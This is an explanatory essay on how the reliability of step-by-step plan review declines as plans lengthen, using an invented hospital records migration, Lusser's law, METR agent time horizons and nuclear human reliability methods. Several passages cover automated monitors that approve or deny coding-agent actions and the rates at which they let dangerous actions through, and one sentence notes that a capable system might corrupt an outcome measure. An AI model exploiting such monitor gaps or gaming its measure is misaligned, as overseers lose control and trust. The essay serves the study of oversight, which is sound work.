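# How the reliability of step-by-step review falls as plans get longer

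## What step-by-step review of a plan is meant to establish

Step-by-step review is a way of checking a long plan one action at a time. A planner, which may be a person, a team or an AI system, writes the plan as a list of separate actions. Reviewers, who may also be people or AI systems, approve or reject each action, and the planner repairs whatever they reject. Once every action is approved, someone carries out the whole plan.

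People who act on a reviewed plan want to know that the plan as a whole will not fail or do harm. But each reviewer judges only whether one action looks right, so they have to infer from the separate approvals that the whole plan is sound. This inference is fairly safe for a plan with five actions. For a plan with several hundred, it can go wrong even when the reviewers are good, because each approval carries a small chance that the reviewer missed a fault, and the plan needs every approval to be right.

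### Where people propose it and where they use it

Judging a plan by its steps is most clearly justified when nobody can judge it by its results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for scientific literature review, describes two ways to supervise a system. One is to supervise outcomes, which means adjusting the system according to how well its final results score. The other is to supervise process, which means asking whether each piece of work is the right thing to do, given how the pieces fit together. In one of the essay's examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and modules, even though they had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by.

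Ought gives two reasons to prefer evaluating process over outcomes. For long tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, outcome data is hard or impossible to get. And any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, so it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure than to do the job. The first reason largely applies to ordinary plans too, because waiting for the outcome is a poor way to check a plan that runs only once and would hurt people if it failed.

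Process supervision requires that the long task break down into short pieces that each make sense alone. Ought calls this factored cognition and describes it as the fundamental problem to solve. It also concedes that there is pressure against modular systems, because a system trained end to end on one overall score can usually beat a modular one on that score, and its parts then lose their separate meaning. Whether process supervision is enough by itself depends heavily on how long the plan is.

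Eric Drexler, writing from the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an "open agency" model that makes plan review a permanent part of how people use advanced AI. He contrasts it with a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, some AI systems produce competing plans on request, others criticise and compare them to help with the selection, and others carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while separate monitoring guides revisions. The plans must be written down because other parts of the agency have to act on them, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He thinks the model suits jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, though a single agent may work well for driving a car.

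Drexler's model describes roles, and he allows that one very capable AI model could fill any or all of them. He claims that separate roles, small increments and visible plans make imperfect safety techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. That seems plausible, but his argument is about structure. It gives no figures for how often a critic lets a bad plan through, though much depends on that rate.

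Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, already work under a rough version of step review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code stops for the user's approval before it runs commands or modifies files. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex by default asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need the network. The user approves or rejects each request as it comes. The main difference from reviewing a written plan is that nobody sees the full list of steps in advance.

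Both companies have since handed much of this reviewing to AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies Codex's requests. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where Codex may act without asking. The separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. The OpenAI team warns against treating this as a guarantee of security. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans.

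An approval rate alone doesn't show how reliable a reviewer is. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be excellent and have very little to catch, or may not be reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that users click reflexively. That is probably part of the explanation, but Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Users may also reject a plan simply because they wanted something else done. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how often reviewers approve faulty actions and, separately, how often they approve good ones.

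### The 200-step plan

Suppose a regional hospital is moving its patient records to a new computer system, and the planner has written a 200-step plan for the move. The early steps list the data and match the old system's codes to the new system's. Later steps load the records, switch the wards over and retire the old system.

The hospital is invented, but real moves between systems involve the same difficulties. Schreiber and Garber (2020), in *Data Migration*, describe two that they helped to lead. At Reliant Medical Group, a practice in Massachusetts, Garber matched about 100,000 terms between systems and loaded more than 100 million records. At Holy Spirit Hospital in Pennsylvania, staff re-entered the essential information by hand and switched systems at midnight on a weekend, with about 180 patients in the hospital.

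Here are two steps from the invented plan.

> Step 64. Load past visits only after all patient registrations have loaded. Set aside any visit whose patient number does not exist in the new system, and list it for a clerk to check.

> Step 118. For each child under two, copy the number in the old weight field (pounds) into the new weight field (kilograms).

Step 64 is sound because it follows the order that Reliant used, patients first and then their visits. Notes, orders and results attach to a visit, which must already exist. Step 118 is flawed because it copies the number without converting it from pounds to kilograms, so a baby who weighs 11 pounds, or about 5 kilograms, is entered in the new system as 11 kilograms. A doctor who sets a dose by weight would then prescribe more than twice the right amount. Schreiber and Garber list mixed units, pounds and ounces and metric, among the hazards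 of such conversions. Both units appear in step 118, but it reads smoothly enough that someone who has already approved 117 steps might approve it too.

Unless stated otherwise, we assume that 1% of the plan's steps are flawed before review and that a reviewer approves one flawed step in ten. We chose these round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. They were not measured on a real migration, and anyone judging a real plan would need to replace them.

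### The terms

A *step* is the smallest part of a plan that the planner wrote as a separate action. Step 64 is one step, although it involves loading, setting aside and listing. Another planner might have written it as three, so the number of steps depends partly on how the planner divides the plan. A rate per step therefore means little unless we know how big the steps are.

A *flaw* is a fault in a single step that would make the plan fail or do harm if someone carried out the step as written. The missing conversion in step 118 is a flaw, but a spelling mistake in the same step would not be.

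The *flaw rate* is the share of a plan's steps that are flawed before any review, so it describes only the planner's work. A plan with two flawed steps in 200 has a flaw rate of 1%.

The *miss rate* is the chance that a reviewer approves a flawed step. A reviewer who approves 2 of 20 flawed steps has a miss rate of 10%, however many sound steps she also reviews. This rate differs from the share of approved steps that are flawed, which is far below 10% in the 200-step plan because so few of its steps had flaws.

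The *false rejection rate* is the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound step. If the plan has 198 sound steps and the reviewer rejects 6 of them, the rate is about 3%. A reviewer could bring the miss rate down to zero by rejecting every step, so neither rate means much without the other.

Tests of Claude Code's automated check show the trade-off between false rejections and misses, which Anthropic calls false positives and false negatives. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked the actions the filter had flagged, false rejections fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions, but one would expect misses to rise, since the second stage can only release actions the first stage blocked.

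*Plan-level assurance* is the probability that an approved plan contains no undetected flaw. If a later inspection finds every remaining flaw in 50 similar approved plans, and 40 of the plans have none, plan-level assurance was about 80%. A plan with one undetected flaw counts the same as a plan with six. If the steps are independent, plan-level assurance is the product of each step's probability of having no undetected flaw.

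### What independence means

Two events are independent when knowing how one turned out doesn't help you predict the other. If you toss two coins, each lands heads half the time whatever the other does, so both land heads a quarter of the time. You can multiply the chances because the coins don't affect each other. If you glue the coins together side by side, both heads up, each still lands heads half the time, but they always land the same way, so the chance of two heads is a half. Multiplying would give a quarter, which is wrong even though the chance for each coin is right.

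Treating the steps of a plan as independent means assuming that each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flawed, regardless of whether other steps are flawed. In real plans, the flaws are somewhat linked. A planner who forgets that the old system stores weights in pounds will probably make the same mistake in the steps for older children and growth charts.

Dependence between steps can make a plan more likely to be free of flaws than the calculation suggests. If 100 plans of 200 steps contain 200 flaws in total, the flaw rate is 1%. Only a minority of the plans have no flaws if the flaws fall at random, but ninety have none if the flaws all fall in the other ten, twenty to a plan. Independence is a reasonable simplification to start from, but someone judging a real plan should ask which of its steps share an author, a data source or an assumption.

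### Faults that lie in no single step

This arithmetic leaves out faults that lie in how steps combine. Suppose one step of the hospital's plan closes all open laboratory orders in the old system on Saturday night, so that nobody acts on them twice, and a later step copies all open laboratory orders into the new system on Sunday morning. Each step is sensible alone, but by Sunday there are no open orders left to copy, and the patients' tests are lost. A reviewer who judges one step at a time would approve both and, by the definition of a flaw, would be right to do so, so even a miss rate of zero gives no protection against such faults. A plan works only if it has no flawed steps and no bad combinations, and the chance of both cannot be higher than the chance of the first alone. If the per-step chances are correct and the steps are independent, their product is therefore an upper limit on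 the chance that the plan works.

Safety engineers know this kind of fault well. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces a hazard analysis method that assumes accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on fruit fly videos. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label moves by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but each label may now describe the wrong moment.

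Something similar happened at Holy Spirit's clinics, where staff transferred charts in order of each patient's next appointment. The rule was sensible, but Schreiber and Garber found that it left out people who were due for a blood test and had no upcoming appointment, including patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Some of their test orders existed only in the old system. This led to longer waits and interrupted the work of nurses and laboratory staff.

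When the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began moving its hospitals to a new records system, the new system sent prescriptions to a shared database that hospitals still on the old system used for their safety checks. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) reports that the original tests concentrated on the transfer into the database and did not verify what users of the old system would see. A reviewer could have approved every test in that plan and still missed the fault, because the plan did not include a test of what those users would see. The VA regarded all of the approximately 250,000 patients with prescriptions or allergies on file at sites using the new system as at risk.

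In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2024) told a congressional subcommittee about one affected patient, who had adrenal insufficiency and entered a residential programme at a site on the old system. A pharmacist checked the patient's medications before admission and a nurse practitioner checked them again on arrival. Neither could see the latest prednisone order, which came from a site on the new system, so the patient went without a critical drug and was behaving strangely by the fifth day. The patient eventually found the active order on their own phone and went to an emergency room. One of the errors behind the VA's bad data was a coding mistake rather than a fault in how the parts worked together, and a reviewer of that piece of software might have caught it.

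## Calculating what approval of every step says about the whole

We assume that the hospital's plan can go wrong only through a flaw in one of its 200 steps, not through faults between steps. If the steps are independent, plan-level assurance depends only on the number of steps (n), the flaw rate (q) and the miss rate (m).

### From one step to the whole plan

With the hospital's flaw rate of 1% and miss rate of 10%, the chance that any single step is flawed and the reviewer approves it anyway is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

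r = q × m = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

The product qm is the *residual flaw rate*, the chance that a step is still flawed after review. Otherwise the step is sound, either because the planner got it right at first or because the reviewer caught the flaw and the planner repaired it. (We assume for now that repairs always work.) So a step is sound after review with probability 1 − qm, or 99.9%.

Multiplying this chance over all n steps gives the figure for the whole plan.

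plan-level assurance = (1 − qm)^n = 0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

Without a reviewer, every flaw stays in the plan, so the chance of a flawless plan is (1 − q)^n, or 0.99^200, which is about 13%. Review raises that chance to 82%, but nearly one in five approved plans still contains an undetected flaw.

When qm is small, a quick way to estimate (1 − qm)^n is e^(−nqm), which is very close to it. Here e is about 2.718 and nqm is the average number of undetected flaws per plan. The hospital's plan averages 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 undetected flaws, and e^(−0.2) is again 82%. If the average were one undetected flaw per plan, only 37% of plans would have none.

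### How long a plan can be

The *length limit* is the largest number of steps at which assurance still meets a chosen target, A. Setting the assurance equal to A and solving for n gives this limit.

(1 − qm)^n = A

n × ln(1 − qm) = ln A

n = ln A / ln(1 − qm)

The limit is the result rounded down to a whole step. With the hospital's rates, it is 10 steps for 99% assurance, 51 for 95%, 105 for 90% and 692 for 50%. For strict targets, you can skip the logarithms and divide the acceptable chance of failure by the residual flaw rate. For a 1% chance of failure, this gives 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 steps.

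The table gives the assurance of a 200-step plan for several flaw rates and miss rates, with the length limit for 90% assurance in brackets.

| Flaw rate (q) | No review | m = 50% | m = 20% | m = 10% | m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% (105) | 90% (210) | 96% (526) | 98% (1,053) | 99% (2,107) |
| 1% | 13% (10) | 37% (21) | 67% (52) | 82% (105) | 90% (210) |
| 2% | 2% (5) | 13% (10) | 45% (26) | 67% (52) | 82% (105) |
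| 5% | under 0.01% (2) | 0.6% (4) | 13% (10) | 37% (21) | 61% (42) |

The same entries recur because only the product of the planner's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate matters. Halving either rate doubles the length limit, apart from rounding. If the hospital's reviewer missed 5% of flawed steps instead of 10%, the limit for 90% assurance would rise from 105 steps to 210, and the 200-step plan would just fit.

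But doubling helps little when the target is strict. To reach 99% assurance on the 200-step plan with the same planner, the reviewer could miss only about one flaw in 200.

The miss rate on its own gives no answer at all. In the column for a 10% miss rate, assurance runs from 98% down to 37%, with the same reviewer and the same number of steps. Someone who knew only the miss rate would have to allow for the possibility that every step was flawed, and then the chance of a clean plan would be less than one in a billion. Past reviews can supply the missing number. If a reviewer with a 10% miss rate has found 9 real flaws per 1,000 steps, there were probably about 10, which makes the flaw rate 1%. (How to get a believable miss rate is a harder problem, and the next section takes it up.)

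### Catching every flaw, and having a clean plan

The chance that a plan is clean after review is higher than the chance that the reviewer caught every flaw in a flawed plan, because some plans had no flaws to begin with. The hospital's plan has two flaws on average. If a plan has exactly two flaws, a reviewer with a 10% miss rate catches both 81% of the time. Among all 200-step plans that start with at least one flaw, she catches every flaw in 79%. When plans that start with no flaws are included, 82% are clean after review.

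The two answers differ more when the planner is more careful. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, the finished plan is free of flaws 98% of the time, but when the planner does introduce flaws, the reviewer catches them all only 89% of the time.

Review cut the chance of a flawed plan from 87% to 18% for the hospital, and from 18% to 2% for the careful planner. A careless planner with a flaw rate of 5% produces a plan with ten flaws on average. The reviewer removes nine of them on average, but the plan still has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Of the three reviews, this one catches the most flaws, yet its plan is the most likely to still have one. A long list of caught flaws is therefore a reason to worry about what remains, since it suggests that the flaw rate was high.

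If we know the flaw rate and the miss rate, a plan whose 200 steps were all approved at first reading still has about an 82% chance of being clean. The lack of rejections changes almost nothing, because each approved step has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a flaw, whatever the reviewer did with the others. In practice people rarely know the rates that well, and a run without rejections is then as ambiguous as any other high approval rate.

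### False rejections add up too

If the false rejection rate is f, a flawless plan of n steps passes review without a rejection with probability (1 − f)^n. At a rate of 3%, only about 0.2% of flawless 200-step plans would pass (0.97^200). Even at 0.4%, the rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage check, only 45% of flawless 200-action runs would finish without a block.

For this reason, a rule that throws out any plan with a rejected step would discard nearly all good long plans. Sending only the rejected steps back to the planner wastes much less work, but the planner will spend most of the time on false alarms. With a 3% false rejection rate, the hospital's planner gets about eight steps back, and fewer than two of them have a real flaw.

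Rewriting these steps can also introduce flaws. Suppose the planner rewrites every rejected step and 1% of the rewrites are flawed, the same rate as in the original plan. Plan-level assurance then falls from 82% to 76% if nobody reviews the rewrites, but only to 81% if the reviewer checks them as carefully as the other steps. The assumption that rewrites always work therefore makes little difference as long as someone reviews them.

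### Lusser's law and the argument about language models

Engineers know this multiplication as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who studied the reliability of complex systems after the Second World War. The law applies to components in series, meaning that the whole works only if every component works. If the components fail independently, the reliability of the whole is the product of their separate reliabilities. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out the simple case we have been using, in which all the components are equally reliable. A series can be less reliable than any of its components. Each step in the hospital's reviewed plan is at least 99.9% likely to be sound, but the whole plan is only 82% likely to be.

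The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) used the same formula in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* to argue that large language models "are doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the chance that the whole answer is correct shrinks with length, just as plan-level assurance does. LeCun thought that only a major redesign could fix this.

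Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from an error. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and PPC Land reports that he stated it openly in a later version of his slide, from 2025.

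Recovery probably matters more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. Suppose a system goes off track at 1% of steps and, once off, has a 10% chance per step of recovering. After 200 steps, it has a 91% chance of being on track, compared with 13% under the formula without recovery, and that chance stays near 91% however long the system continues. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no data, but some real mechanisms would produce it. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs can reject a bad line so that the system goes back and tries another.

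This is a good reply to LeCun, because the assumption that errors can't be undone is doubtful for a model that checks its own work. But the assumption is fairly accurate for a fixed plan. The flaw rate already accounts for mistakes the planner notices while writing, and the miss rate accounts for those the reviewer notices. After approval, someone carries out the steps as written, so the weights that step 118 copies in pounds stay wrong unless somebody stops to look at them.

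### Testing the formula on AI agents

Researchers can test whether success falls with length in this way by giving AI agents tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this mainly with software tasks, and measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

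Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far the agent has got. The chances of getting through each minute multiply, as the reliabilities of components do in Lusser's law, so the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord attributed this pattern to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, any one of which can fail the whole task, and to agents being poor at recovering from mistakes.

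Under the model, every agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). (The hospital's plan has the same ratio, with a length limit of 223 steps for 80% assurance and 692 for 50%.) METR's measurements, however, give lower ratios.

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
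| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 min | 2 h 42 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

Ord knew the first of these ratios and thought it close enough, given the noise. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reports, is much harder to attribute to noise. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon is 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and even the lowest value would give a ratio of only 0.25 if the 80% figure is right.

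The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview is weaker than it looks. The 80% horizon comes from a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the interval for the 50% horizon as 8.5 to 55 hours. At 8.5 hours, the ratio would be 0.36, slightly above the prediction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of August 2026, METR had added no models to that page since Mythos Preview.

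Still, the low ratios are a general pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to rise or fall. For every AI model, the best fit was a hazard rate that falls as the task goes on. Agents would then do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on long ones.

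### Why unequal tasks look like a falling hazard rate

Another possible explanation, which Ord had already raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper, is that the hazard rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Across both kinds, the agent's 80% horizon is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The hazard rate doesn't fall during any task, but it seems to fall because the agent fails nearly all of the longer hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are almost all on easy ones.

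In METR's data, tasks of similar length vary widely in how reliably an agent completes them. METR runs each agent six times on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of the tasks would have given six identical results.

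Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the two explanations cannot be told apart from a curve of success against task length. METR's type of curve is compatible with a constant hazard rate in every task if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. It is also compatible with a rising hazard rate. All the cases above meet the condition on the horizons, except perhaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, whose figures leave some doubt.

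Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, even when some tasks are much harder than others. If the rate falls, two successes should be rarer than one success on the longer task. Zhao compared the two in METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human experts. The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that task difficulty is spread the same way at every length. It is still unclear how the hazard rate changes within a task, but the low ratios alone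 are poor evidence that agents become more reliable as they go.

The same averaging affects plans. Suppose that half of the hospital's plans come from a careful planner with a flaw rate of 0.1% and half from a hurried one with a flaw rate of 1.9%, so the average is still 1%. After review, 83% of their 200-step plans are clean, close to the 82% originally calculated. But this pooled figure combines 98% for the careful planner with only 68% for the hurried one. For 692-step plans, even the pooled figure differs from the calculation, since 60% are clean and the formula with a single flaw rate predicts 50%. Anyone judging a particular plan should therefore use the flaw rate for that planner and that kind of work, if there are enough past plans to estimate it.

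## Estimating how often a human reviewer misses a flawed step

The hospital's 10% miss rate was a round number. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often need a better-founded estimate of how often people get a task wrong, usually before anyone has counted the errors. They use human reliability analysis, which began in the 1950s with studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides the work into three phases. The analyst identifies the errors people could make, models how those errors combine, and gives each one a probability.

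The *human error probability* is the chance that a person who attempts a task once will get it wrong. A miss rate is the human error probability for spotting the flaw in a flawed step. The false rejection rate needs its own estimate because it applies to a different task, recognising a sound step.

### THERP

Several later methods borrow from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed at Sandia, a US government laboratory. The 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (final edition 1983) sets out ten steps. The analyst describes the system, working conditions, staff and their jobs, and looks for places where errors are likely. For each possible error, the analyst then estimates how likely someone is to make it, how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected, and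 how much harm would follow. The first two estimates are our flaw rate and miss rate.

Step 118 of the hospital's plan copies babies' weights from a field in pounds to a field in kilograms without converting them. To estimate how often a reviewer would miss this flaw, the analyst first breaks the review into four actions. The reviewer has to find the old field's unit in the specification, find the new field's unit, notice that the units differ, and see that the step doesn't convert the weights. If she has a 1% chance of failing at each action, and the failures are independent, her miss rate is about 4%.

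Analysts have some choice in how finely they divide a task. Kelly and Boring point out that turning off a machine could count as one action, or as finding the switch, turning it, and checking that a green light has gone out. If an analyst applies an error probability meant for the whole task to each part, the estimated chance of error for the task will be too high.

Next, the analyst finds the closest match to each action in the handbook's tables and reads off a *nominal* probability, the value before any adjustment. The analyst then adjusts it for conditions such as stress and the person's experience. Finally, the analyst allows for *recovery*, which is anything that corrects an error before it does harm, such as an alarm, an automatic safety system, or a person who checks someone else's work.

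Kelly and Boring show how to combine the numbers in an example from a reactor. Operators must restore two power supplies and then close at least one of two valves. They have a 1% chance of failing to restore each supply, a 1% chance of failing to close the first valve, and a 50% chance of failing to close the second. Both valves must stay open for the valve task to fail, so its probability is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. Any of the three failures ruins the whole job, so the analyst adds 1%, 1% and 0.5% to get about 2.5%. (The 50% looks high, but people who have just failed to close one valve may well fail to close the next.)

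Swain and Guttmann's handbook treats checking as a separate task. One of its tables covers how often a checker misses another person's error, and another covers operators and maintainers who check valves. Analysts should use the values from the 1983 edition rather than the earlier draft, which Swain and Guttmann issued for interim use and comment.

### How uncertain the values are

Analysts usually attach an *error factor* to a nominal probability. They treat the nominal value as a median, dividing it by the error factor for a low estimate and multiplying it by the error factor for a high one. The true value should lie between these estimates about 90% of the time. In Kelly and Boring's example, a probability of 0.1% with an error factor of 5 has a range of 0.02% to 0.5%.

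With the same error factor, the hospital's 10% miss rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 50%, and plan-level assurance for the 200 steps could be anything from 96% down to 37%. The range is also lopsided, so the mean is higher than the median. Risk models normally use the mean, which for an error factor of 5 is about 1.6 times the median if the distribution is lognormal, as is usually assumed. The hospital's 10% would become 16%.

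Kelly and Boring also give rough ranges for human performance. Average performance is one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts, and exceptionally good performance is one in every 10,000 to 100,000. Poor performance ranges from one error in ten attempts to an error every time. They warn that regulators may be tempted to demand lower error rates than people can achieve. Our reviewer, with a 10% miss rate, is at the better end of the poor range. That rating may be too harsh, since the ranges cover all kinds of tasks, and finding someone else's mistake may well be harder than doing an ordinary task correctly.

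### Newer methods

HEART, which dates from 1986, works similarly to THERP. The analyst picks the closest match from a list of predefined tasks, then adjusts its error probability for the conditions. With either method, the result depends heavily on whether the list contains anything like the task being assessed.

SPAR-H, a method the NRC uses, doesn't need the matching because it puts all tasks into two broad classes. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) gives its nominal error rates as 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that the 0.1% comes from error rates for very simple actions, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. "Diagnosis" covers every kind of thinking, from working out what is wrong in a confusing situation to just deciding to act. Reviewing a step is nearly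 all diagnosis, since the only action is marking the step approved or rejected.

The analyst then multiplies the nominal value by a number for each of eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, experience and training, written procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. On the diagnosis worksheet that Kelly and Boring reproduce, barely adequate time and low experience each multiply the error probability by 10. A poor procedure multiplies it by 5, a missing or misleading display multiplies it by 50, and high experience halves it.

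These multipliers can easily produce an alarmingly high error estimate, and Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to change a condition from its normal rating only if there is enough information to judge it and it clearly affects performance. Analysts should also avoid counting the same cause twice. If a reviewer is short of time only because the step is complex, the analyst should choose either time or complexity as the main problem.

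The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, is an attempt to base such estimates on better data. Its data report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra), states that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The report draws on records from working plants, simulator studies, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement, and sorts the results into 27 tables. Three tables give base error probabilities, which depend on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 show how much conditions such as noise, fatigue or interruptions change the error rate. Others cover the lowest error rates people achieve and how people recover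 from errors.

IDHEAS separates failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams, and has a separate probability for running out of time. This division suits review better than SPAR-H's single class of diagnosis. The hospital's reviewer could read step 118 without noticing the word "pounds", which would be a failure of detection. She could notice both units without realising that the number has to change. Or she could realise it and approve the step anyway, assuming the new system converts weights automatically. Better layout might help with the first mistake but would do little for the third.

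Kelly and Boring use classroom exercises that show how easily detection fails. One asks students to count the letter f in a sentence about finished files and scientific study. There are six, but three are in the word "of", which readers tend to skip. Another shows short phrases in which the last word of one line is repeated at the start of the next. A fluent reader takes in the meaning and misses the repetition. Step 118 is risky for a similar reason, because its fault is a missing conversion and there is no wrong word to notice.

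### Step 118 under two methods

We can see how much the choice of method matters by estimating the miss rate for step 118 twice, first with SPAR-H and then with the cause-based decision tree method, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published in 1992. In both estimates, the reviewer checks the written step against a specification that gives the units of both weight fields.

The decision tree method lists eight ways an operator's thinking can go wrong. Four concern information, such as misreading a display, and four concern the written procedure, such as missing a relevant instruction. Each has a tree of yes-or-no questions that leads to a probability, and the analyst adds up the eight results. EPRI designed the method for control-room crews who follow procedures after something goes wrong in the plant. Using it for a desk review therefore goes beyond its intended purpose,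 but most of the questions about procedures still apply if we treat the specification as the procedure.

Suppose first that the specification is a single, clearly worded document with a separate numbered item for the units, and that the reviewer ticks off each item and has enough time. Seven of the eight trees give a negligible probability, so the estimated miss rate is the 0.3% from the tree for missing a relevant instruction. Under SPAR-H, none of these conditions changes the nominal value for diagnosis, so the estimate is 1%.

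Now suppose the units appear only in the middle of a paragraph. The decision tree for missed instructions classes this as a hidden instruction and gives a 10% chance of a miss. In SPAR-H, we could rate the specification as "available, but poor", which multiplies the 1% base rate by 5, giving 5%.

In the last case, the paragraph is also worded unusually, and the reviewer is new and has not been trained to read it. The decision tree for misinterpreted instructions adds 3%, for a total of 13%. In SPAR-H, low experience multiplies the previous 5% by 10, giving 50%.

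The table shows these miss rates. The figure in brackets is the assurance each rate would give the 200-step plan if it applied to every step. The table leaves out SPAR-H's 0.1% for action so that the SPAR-H rates, like those from the decision trees, cover only the thinking.

| Conditions | SPAR-H | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a separate numbered item, items ticked off | 1% (98%) | 0.3% (99%) |
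| Units in the middle of a paragraph | 5% (90%) | 10% (82%) |
| Same, with unusual wording and a new, untrained reviewer | 50% (37%) | 13% (77%) |

The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of two to four, and neither method always gives the higher one. This is partly because SPAR-H multiplies the effects of bad conditions while the decision trees add them, so SPAR-H's estimate rises faster as the number of bad conditions grows. Our ratings also involve judgement. An analyst who rated the specification "incomplete" instead of "poor" would use a multiplier of 20 and get an estimate of 20% in the middle row.

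Conditions affect the estimated miss rate far more than the choice of method does. From the best case to the worst, the rate rises by a factor of 50 in SPAR-H and more than 40 in the decision trees. So anyone setting up a review should probably spend less time choosing a method and more time making the specification easy to check against. Putting each unit in its own numbered item takes little effort, and both methods predict that it would prevent most of the misses in the middle row.

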